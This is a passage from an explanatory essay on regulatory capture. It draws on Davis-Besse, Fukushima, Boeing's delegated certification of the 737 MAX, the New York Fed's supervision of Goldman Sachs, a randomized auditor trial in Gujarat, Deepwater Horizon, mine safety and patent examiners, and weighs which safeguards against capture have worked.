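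The director accepted the offer. Nobody kept minutes of the meeting or a list of who attended, and the NRC took a year to put its reasons in writing.

The second vote reversed the burden of proof. In August the NRC had asked FirstEnergy to show that waiting was safe, but by the end of November, staff who wanted a shutdown had to argue that an accident was likely within eleven weeks.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on schedule and removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from its lid. In March workers found a hole the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through all six inches of carbon steel, and only the lining, which had begun to bulge and crack, was holding back the water.

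### How much did FirstEnergy's costs matter?

The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Shutting the plant down early would have cost the company revenue, and the plant would have had to stop again a few months later to refuel. One of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies, and its staff said openly that they had considered the expense.

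The inspector general also found that many of the staff wanted absolute proof of a leak, although the regulations let the NRC act if it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe. As GAO pointed out, the NRC could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. Some officials worried about defending an order in court, but this worry was unnecessary because FirstEnergy's president had told the director in November that the plant would shut down voluntarily if the NRC's experts were still not convinced.

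Nine days after the report, the NRC's chairman replied on behalf of all the commissioners in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He accepted part of one finding and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff had allowed the delay only after agreeing unanimously that it was safe. The August request had always let companies make a case for a later date. The cracks turned out to be about as bad as the staff had predicted, and none was an immediate danger. The hole was a separate problem that the NRC had not known about. He accepted that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was promising.

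Meserve was right about hindsight. A December shutdown would have revealed the hole only about six weeks earlier, after years of corrosion, so the missed warnings of the 1990s mattered more than the delay. But he relied too heavily on the unanimous vote, which was on a narrower question than the earlier, divided vote. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's own estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. GAO could not say whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had kept so few records of how it was made.

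FirstEnergy, which later admitted paying for Ohio's nuclear subsidy, also misled the NRC. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) reports that the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the regulator. An NRC official said the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. That claim is hard to believe in full, because FirstEnergy's own analysis at a public meeting with the NRC on November 28, 2001 estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. The false statements help explain why the NRC misjudged the state of the lid, but not why it demanded so much proof.

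Davis-Besse meets some of the conditions for corrosive capture. The plant's license set a clear standard by allowing no leak of this kind, and FirstEnergy lobbied and lied to get its delay. But capture has to be repeated, and this was one delay of about six weeks. The NRC's demand for proof and its trust in a good performer are more likely to be patterns, but nobody has traced either to pressure from the industry. GAO counted only one order to shut down an operating reactor in the NRC's first 28 years, issued in 1987 after operators fell asleep in a control room. The NRC may have been timid, or companies may usually have given way before it had to issue an order, as most of the 12 did in 2001.

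### What Japan knew before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down because they had no power for cooling. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said nobody could have foreseen such a wave.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. Its ten members, who included a seismologist, a chemist and two lawyers, held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between regulator and company as regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Their report, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, appeared in July 2012. The commission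 rejected TEPCO's excuse, saying that the company and its regulators had "deliberately postponed decisions" or made convenient ones, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

The main reactors stood about 10 meters above the sea. In 2002 a government panel warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along that part of the coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the warning to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 meters at the plant. Their managers doubted the panel's method and asked an engineering society to study it before TEPCO built any new defenses. By 2009 the company was planning for a tsunami of about 6 meters. It gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

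Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the Fukushima Daiichi site could black out the plant. The Diet commission found that NISA also knew TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave the company no specific instructions to do so. Japan's guidelines told power companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power. When another government safety body reconsidered this guidance in the early 1990s, it asked the companies to write the justification for keeping the guidance.

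In 2006 NISA told power companies to check their old reactors against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO was due to finish by 2009, but it privately moved its deadline to 2016. Precautions against severe accidents remained voluntary, and the power companies lobbied to keep them that way. They feared that admitting old reactors needed improvement would lead to lawsuits and shutdowns.

NISA was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, so Japan had never separated regulation from promotion as the United States did in 1974. Officials changed jobs every few years, often between promotion and regulation, and few stayed long enough to become experts. NISA hired some specialists from the industry because few other people had the knowledge. Retired officials often joined the companies they had overseen, a custom called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Toru Ishida, who had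 run the ministry's energy agency, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, months after leaving the government.

Fukushima is much better evidence of corrosive capture than Davis-Besse, because the regulators gave in repeatedly over about twenty years and the companies lobbied for what they got. It is less certain that a tougher regulator would have prevented the disaster. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe evacuees damages, because the earthquake was much larger than forecast and a seawall based on the forecast would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight buildings.

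### Was Japanese culture to blame?

The Diet commission's inquiry was one of four, and *Lessons From Fukushima*, which compares them, notes that the organizers of each expected the others to be biased. The main criticism of the Diet report, however, was about how it explained the disaster. In the preface to the English edition, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. The report's conclusions are open to the same objection because, as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, they trace the disaster to "organizational and regulatory systems" and not to the competence of any individual.

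Curtis seems to be right. Another Japanese company had built its Onagawa plant farther up the coast, nearly 15 meters above the sea, and the plant survived the same tsunami. American regulators also deferred to a company at Davis-Besse. A ministry's two conflicting duties are a more useful explanation than national character, partly because a legislature can change them.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the economy ministry. NRA staff generally may not go back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The agency's 2013 standards cover large tsunamis and long blackouts, and they apply to old reactors as well as new ones. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a restart application for the first time, because there might be an active fault under the reactor, at Tsuruga. Most of the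 NRA's original staff came from NISA, which suggests that the new structure and rules made a difference.

The NRA still faces pressure, though. In 2023 the government wanted to let some reactors run for more than 60 years, and the NRA approved the necessary rule change by four votes to one. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said no new scientific knowledge justified the change.

### The White House and the NRC

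In the United States, the recent dispute is about pressure from the president. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which criticizes the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the downsides of having too little nuclear power. The order sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and a November 2026 deadline for the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations. It also tells the agency to reconsider its assumption that even a small dose of radiation carries some risk, and to cut back the panel of outside experts that had doubts about the Lake Erie reactor in the 1950s.

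In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a reason. The 1974 law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. The White House said organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. The order has also affected the agency's priorities. During a lapse in government funding, a notice on the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* web page listed work under the order among the critical activities that would continue.

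Supporters of these changes have a reasonable case. The NRC has often been slow, and delay does harm if the alternative is burning coal or gas. In 2024 Congress, with support from both parties, told the agency not to restrict nuclear power unnecessarily. An elected government may decide to accept a little more risk in exchange for more electricity. These arguments support changing the standards in public, but they do less to justify dismissing a commissioner. A dismissal gives the other commissioners a reason to worry about their jobs when they vote on a particular reactor.

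The effect on safety is hard to measure so far. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming well ahead of its original schedule, which could reflect either greater efficiency or fear at the agency.

Government pressure in favor of an industry differs from capture by that industry, even if companies benefit equally from both. The U.S. government promoted nuclear power in the 1950s to beat the Soviet Union, and in 2025 to get more electricity, partly for AI data centers. There is some evidence that the industry helped cause the 2025 change. Reactor companies had lobbied for faster licensing, and one had joined two states in suing the NRC, but the president might have done the same without them. Different causes of regulatory failure also need different remedies. Restricting moves between the NRC and the industry would not protect a commissioner from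 presidential pressure. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant failed to recognize corrosion, a problem that job security would not have fixed.

The evidence of industry influence is stronger at the Department of Energy. Another order in May 2025 directed the department to approve some test reactors itself, without an NRC license. This partly reunites the two duties that Congress separated in 1974. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety rules for these reactors and shown the new versions to the companies but not to the public. Even if the White House chose the policy, this access would have given the companies a chance to influence the details before anyone else could object.

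## What happens when a company helps to inspect itself?

The NRC relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own reactor, and Japanese officials asked power companies to justify a guideline that suited the companies. Many regulators go further and use delegated oversight, in which the regulated firm, or someone it pays, does some of the inspection or certification work for the regulator.

Governments usually let a company help inspect itself because it already has the experts, the data and the test equipment. To check every part of a new airliner independently, a government would need engineers who knew the design as well as its designers, and it would have to find work for them between new models. The manufacturer has to run most of the tests anyway. But the people who do the checking then depend on the company for a salary or for next year's contract.

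Some regulators avoid this by stationing their own inspectors inside the company, which creates a different kind of closeness. The best evidence on these arrangements comes from aircraft, banks and factory pollution. It concerns safety rather than prices, although in banking the harm is financial.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before an airline can carry passengers in it. For decades it has let some of the manufacturers' engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these engineers itself, and they reported to it. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees.

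Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to fly so much like earlier 737s that their pilots would need no simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if they needed it. But the MAX had larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the plane was already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down again and again.

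*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of what followed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed.

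In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that the software could move the tail surface by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could act at lower speeds. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not know about the change when it let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived that group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

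The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the House staff blamed, among other things, production pressure, a culture of concealment, and "conflicted representation", their term for employees being expected to serve both the FAA and Boeing. When Boeing surveyed those employees in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

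AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old design, and its staff did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. If this could happen without anyone breaking the certification rules, punishing rule-breakers won't prevent the next case.

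It is harder to say whether the FAA was captured. The House staff documented other safety disputes in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected, and those look like corrosive capture. MCAS differs because the FAA never knew enough to choose in Boeing's favor. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a captured agency learns something damaging and conceals it. With MCAS, the people who learned the damaging information were already on Boeing's payroll, so Boeing did not need to win over the agency.

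Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that even after the crashes, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An earlier assumption about that reaction time had proved wrong. The FAA replied that the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

### Boeing's authority since 2020

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the company may not interfere with that person's work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot. Two months later, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, made 14 recommendations. The office's auditors still doubted that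 the FAA could spot the next serious risk at Boeing.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the new law found that Boeing had reorganized to protect the employees who acted for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay or the order of furloughs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not put back four bolts. This was a manufacturing failure that had little to do with the certification of the design. The FAA limited Boeing's output and sent more inspectors to its factories.

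Since then the FAA has returned some work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's delegated authority for three years. The agency had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began letting the company issue some of them again, in alternate weeks. This could be a useful experiment, because if the FAA's inspectors keep finding more faults in their weeks than Boeing's do in theirs, the agency will have good reason to take the work back.

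### Government inspectors with desks at the company

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They work for the government, can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and can stay at one site for at most seven years. Much of what they check is physical, and the plant's license sets numerical values for many of the limits. But access does little good if inspectors see signs of a problem and don't recognize them, as happened at Davis-Besse.

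Large American banks also have resident examiners, who check whether a bank is sound and obeys the law. Research on their ratings suggests that they learn things the bank's published accounts don't contain, and that being on site helps. At the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, however, examiners noticed problems and little happened afterward.

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed dozens of employees and gave Dudley a confidential 27-page report, which the investigative news organization ProPublica describes. Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, managers watered down findings until everyone could agree on them, and many supervisors deferred to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within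 three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out, and he refused.

Beim advised hiring outspoken experts. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in bank compliance, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014.

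Some of the recordings concern a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, which needed to show its own regulators that it had enough capital. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman took over some shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners let the matter drop. Afterward, one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although the law required the bank to answer whatever the Fed asked.

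Segarra's main task was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not, and examiners with the same specialty at other banks agreed. Silva then noticed a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code would not meet the Fed's guidance, and the Goldman executive in charge of conflicts had told Segarra that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Silva spent much of a 40-minute meeting urging Segarra to change her conclusion. She declined, and he fired her a week later.

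The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra for her performance, not for raising concerns. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. She could be brusque, and in the recordings she sometimes interrupts her bosses, though a former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air". Goldman pointed out that she had applied several times to work there.

The recordings are rare evidence of how regulators talk among themselves, but they come from one side of a lawsuit and one bank. They also support explanations more innocent than capture. The Santander deal was legal, and the New York Fed's chief lawyer had warned Silva not to claim powers that the Fed didn't have. In the argument about conflicts, Silva agreed that Goldman had to "dramatically improve" its policy and objected only to saying that it had none. Nobody has shown that Goldman asked for any of this, so the case would fail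 the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

The Fed's handling of the disagreement is harder to defend. Segarra offered to accept being overruled once she had submitted her finding, but her bosses wanted her to change it first. If examiners have to agree before anything goes on file, the people above them can't find out that they disagreed.

Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, told a Senate subcommittee that the New York Fed had already acted on many of Beim's recommendations. Examiners spent more time at headquarters and less at the banks, and teams compared several banks at once. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve now made the biggest decisions, and the New York Fed held only three of its 16 seats. Since 2009, the Federal Reserve had also taken 36 public enforcement actions against institutions that the New York Fed supervised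 and imposed $1.2 billion in fines, which a completely captured regulator would be very unlikely to do.

At the same hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), Beim said that the testimony sounded the same as what he had found in 2009. He doubted that the committee would help, because he thought the Fed needed more independent thinkers rather than more layers of review. He also said that examiners need insight as well as numbers, which pushes them to cooperate with the bank. When he was a banker, regulators had come to him to learn what a swap was and left with only a basic grasp of it. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, wanted simpler rules instead, and asked whether a regulator should be able to block a deal that breaks no rules.

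Beim's criticism seems right about Segarra's case, because an extra committee would have received her finding only after her managers had softened it. Comparing banks with each other is more promising. An examiner who has seen five banks' conflict-of-interest policies can better recognize a weak one without relying on Goldman's explanation.

### Does it help to move inspectors around?

The most common precaution against this kind of closeness is rotating examiners. The New York Fed moves examiners to another institution after three to five years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moves the lead examiners of large banks every five years, according to GAO (2019). GAO also found that the office did not require its staff to record important discussions with bankers, so a later reviewer could not tell what had changed an examiner's mind.

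The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates the examiners in charge of a bank but not all of the case managers who help decide how to act on the examiners' findings. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that several FDIC examiners told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that managers had overridden their assessments without consulting them or adequately explaining why. In 2024 the GAO recommended rotating case managers, and it was still urging this in June 2026, according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026).

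Rotating supervisors would not have helped much at Goldman. Silva was new to bank supervision when he took over the team, so he had not spent years growing fond of the bank. If capture can set in within three weeks, moving them every three years is also too slow.

Some evidence suggests that changing inspectors reveals problems. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't pick the easier one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans while a federal supervisor was in charge. These supervisors worked for different agencies, which is a bigger change than replacing an inspector with a colleague from the same agency.

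A closer test of moving individuals comes from a large bank in Argentina, although it involved the bank's own loan officers, not government inspectors. The bank reassigned each officer to new borrowers every three years. As the reassignment approached, officers reported more bad news about their borrowers and their reports became more accurate, probably because a successor would soon find the problems anyway. If inspectors behave the same way, rotation works partly because they expect someone else to check their work.

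### Auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about company-paid inspectors comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors who cheated could lose their license, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

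These rules did not make the audits honest. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average. At that price many auditors could not have taken all the measurements, and everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable.

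The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the money.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
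- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

To score an auditor, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the checker's reading, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the checkers' readings, a measure of how much those readings varied. They averaged the results for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, and the final score was

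Δ = (Δwater + Δair) / 2

A score of zero meant a perfect match. For one measure of water pollution, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per liter and the standard deviation was 203, so an auditor who reported 29 when the checker found 232 would score −1. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

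Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The table shows the share of readings for soot and other airborne particles that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The repeat checks rule out two explanations for the cluster just below the limit. The innocent one is that plants cleaned up only as much as they had to. The other is that the regulator was captured and set the limit where plants could just meet it. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles, but the checkers found 59 percent of plants above it.

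Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants that had not hired them, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting continued under the new system, as the 39 percent in the table shows.

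Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. This result is less solid than the one about honesty. Part of it depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

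The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report was likely to bring a severe response from the regulator only when a plant's pollution was very high. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half.

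Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They could not test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not assign the timing at random. The trial also lasted only two years, and the checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors in a longer one.

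### What would work where measurement is hard

The result most likely to carry over to complex technical work is that the same audit firm reported differently when the plant could no longer choose and pay it. That has little to do with pollution, since an engineer who approves flight-control software also has a reason to be lenient if the manufacturer decides the engineer's promotions. Taking that decision away from the manufacturer should help, though nobody has tested this in a trial. Random assignment would need some changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, but that would also give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

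The repeat checks and accuracy pay depended much more on simple measurement. In Gujarat the auditor and the checker used the same methods at the same pipe or chimney, so a consistent gap between their readings suggested that the auditor was misreporting. But two competent examiners could read Goldman's code of conduct and honestly disagree about whether it amounted to a policy. If examiners earned a bonus for agreeing with each other, they would learn to give the expected answer, which Beim thought was already too common at the New York Fed.

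Parts of a complex evaluation can still be repeated. A second group of pilots could have redone Boeing's 2012 simulator test while someone from the FAA timed them. Tests run by embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to some AI companies, can be repeated too. Repetition is much less useful against a danger nobody has thought to test for, such as the acid at Davis-Besse, because a second inspector following the same checklist would probably miss it too.

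## Which protections against capture have worked?

Few remedies for capture have been tested as rigorously as the one in the Gujarat trial. Moss and Carpenter believe that American agencies already have defenses against the worst kinds of capture, but they admit that research on prevention is at an early stage. The best quantitative evidence comes from patents, where an agency grants property rights, and from securities law, which protects investors from fraud. Evidence about physical safety is thinner and comes mostly from coal mines and offshore drilling.

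### Dividing power between agencies

In 1999 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort formalized the argument that dividing regulatory power between agencies makes capture harder. If one agency knows both what a power plant costs to run and how much the plant pollutes, it can keep quiet about both facts, which is worth a lot to the company. If two agencies know one fact each, each has less to offer, and the company must arrange two secret deals instead of one.

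If Nolan McCarty is right about complex industries, though, splitting oversight between agencies can spread expertise too thinly. An agency with 40 specialists might be able to check a bank's risk model itself, while two agencies with 20 each might both have to ask the bank to explain it.

Two regulators are safer than one only if a company must satisfy both and can't choose the more lenient one. Carpenter and Moss point out that banks can sometimes pick the least rigorous regulator by changing their legal form. In *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse and former Republican congressman James Leach give an example from the savings and loan crisis of the 1970s and 1980s, when "cozy regulation" in a handful of states added to the losses of a federal insurance fund.

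A government can also split an agency by purpose, so that the people who regulate an industry don't have to promote it or raise money from it. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, and the Interior Department did it for offshore oil in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

### The Minerals Management Service

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had about 1,600 employees. It also leased areas for drilling and collected the government's revenue from the companies it regulated. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), the Interior Department decided a month after the spill began to break up the agency. By October 2011 three new bodies had taken over its work.

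The agency looked like a textbook case of capture. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, lists bribery, excessive gifts, and drug use and sexual misconduct involving employees and people from the industry. Much of the worst behavior took place in a Colorado office that sold oil and gas, far from the drilling rigs. But investigators found that some offshore inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts from companies.

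Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, doubts that capture explains as much as people assumed. According to Moss and Carpenter, he found that the industry influenced the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it potentially conflicting goals. Carrigan recalls in *Reform in Real Time* that "Drill, baby, drill" was a popular political chant at the time. *Why Agencies Fail*, an academic's blog post, argues that the agency was doing exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up BP's permits. The post relies partly on an interview with the former head of the agency's Gulf office, who had an obvious reason to shift some of the blame to others.

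*BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, puts more weight on the industry's role, accusing it of exploiting a weak agency for years. Both accounts can be true. Gulf politicians wanted drilling for their own reasons, such as jobs, but oil companies had strong reasons to encourage them, and the two influences are hard to separate. The difference still matters for the remedy. If the pressure came mainly from Congress, a new safety agency would face it too, because it answers to the same Congress.

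Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, had already tested the theory behind such splits by comparing the White House budget office's performance ratings for a broad set of federal agencies. Regulators that also had another kind of job scored worse. But he argues that splitting them can sometimes be worse still, because the different jobs may require close coordination. For instance, people who lease out the seabed and people who inspect the wells on it both need to know what lies underneath. The ratings measured how well agencies met their stated goals, so we can't use them to judge whether a split prevents accidents.

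### Coal mines and political leaders

The Mine Safety and Health Administration inspects American mines, and the president appoints its leaders. In *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (2014), the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied the agency's responses to mining accidents, asking whether leniency toward mining companies comes from the companies or from the inspectors' political superiors. Moss and Carpenter report that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence, and that regulators became more aggressive after highly publicized disasters.

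An appointee's policies are easy to mistake for capture. If a new president's officials prefer persuasion to fines, penalties will fall and mining companies will benefit, whether or not they asked for this or helped elect the president. Rules about gifts to officials or their later jobs would not prevent such leniency, so voters and Congress would have to object to it.

Public attention seems to make mines safer, but as a safeguard it works only after someone has died. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found that after a miner's death, inspections and penalties rose and less severe accidents fell by 14 percent. Some of that fall may have come from frightened managers and miners taking more care, rather than from the inspectors.

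Reporters and families could act earlier if they knew which mines kept breaking the rules. But in January 2026 the agency stopped publishing data from its surprise inspections of repeat violators, as DiGiacomo-Rapp and Northey (2026) report in *Mining watchdog restricts public access to inspection data*.

### Money and expertise

Whoever controls a regulator's funding has power over it. A regulator funded by company fees has a reason to please those companies if they can move to another regulator. If the legislature votes on the regulator's budget every year, companies can lobby the legislature instead. Whitehouse and Leach say that the office overseeing the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 financial crisis lacked staff and expertise, and that the legislators supervising it had conflicts of interest. One solution is to make every regulated company pay a fee set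 by law and let the agency spend the money without asking the legislature for it each year.

Mine safety shows how quickly a regulator can lose resources. KFF Health News' *Feds Chop Enforcement Staff and Halt Rules Meant To Curb Black Lung* reports that in March 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to end the leases on up to three dozen mine safety field offices. In April it fired nearly 900 people, two-thirds of the staff, at the government's research institute for workplace health. The institute's free lung screenings for coal miners stopped, and a federal judge later ordered the government to restore them. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the administration fired a member and dozens of staff from the commission that hears disputes over mine safety citations.

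The administration was cutting many agencies at once, so these cuts are not evidence that mining companies captured anyone. Protected funding might have saved some of the offices, but it would not have stopped the president from firing people. Congress can also take the protection away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget, and in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. The main argument against protected funding is that an agency with a guaranteed income can ignore elected legislators even when they are right.

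Funding matters partly because it pays for expertise. A regulator that can work out the effects of a rule for itself depends less on the industry's explanation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose work Moss and Carpenter summarize, compared three agencies that protect public health, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of their industries, and he attributes much of this to their own scientists. The comparison is small, and the firearms bureau has also had determined opponents in Congress, so its lack of independence may have had little to do with expertise.

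McCarty recommends giving specialists careers and training that are "more autonomous from the regulated industry". But companies usually pay more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, estimate that an American patent examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years. An examiner with a law degree can earn as much as $160,000 in a first job at a law firm.

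### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Many patent examiners leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty, so examiners could not pick out the easy ones from a favorite firm.

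Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. If an examiner normally granted 60 of every 100 applications, the future employer would get about 68 to 71. Other researchers later cited those patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that the patents were worse. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, where they might have hoped to find work.

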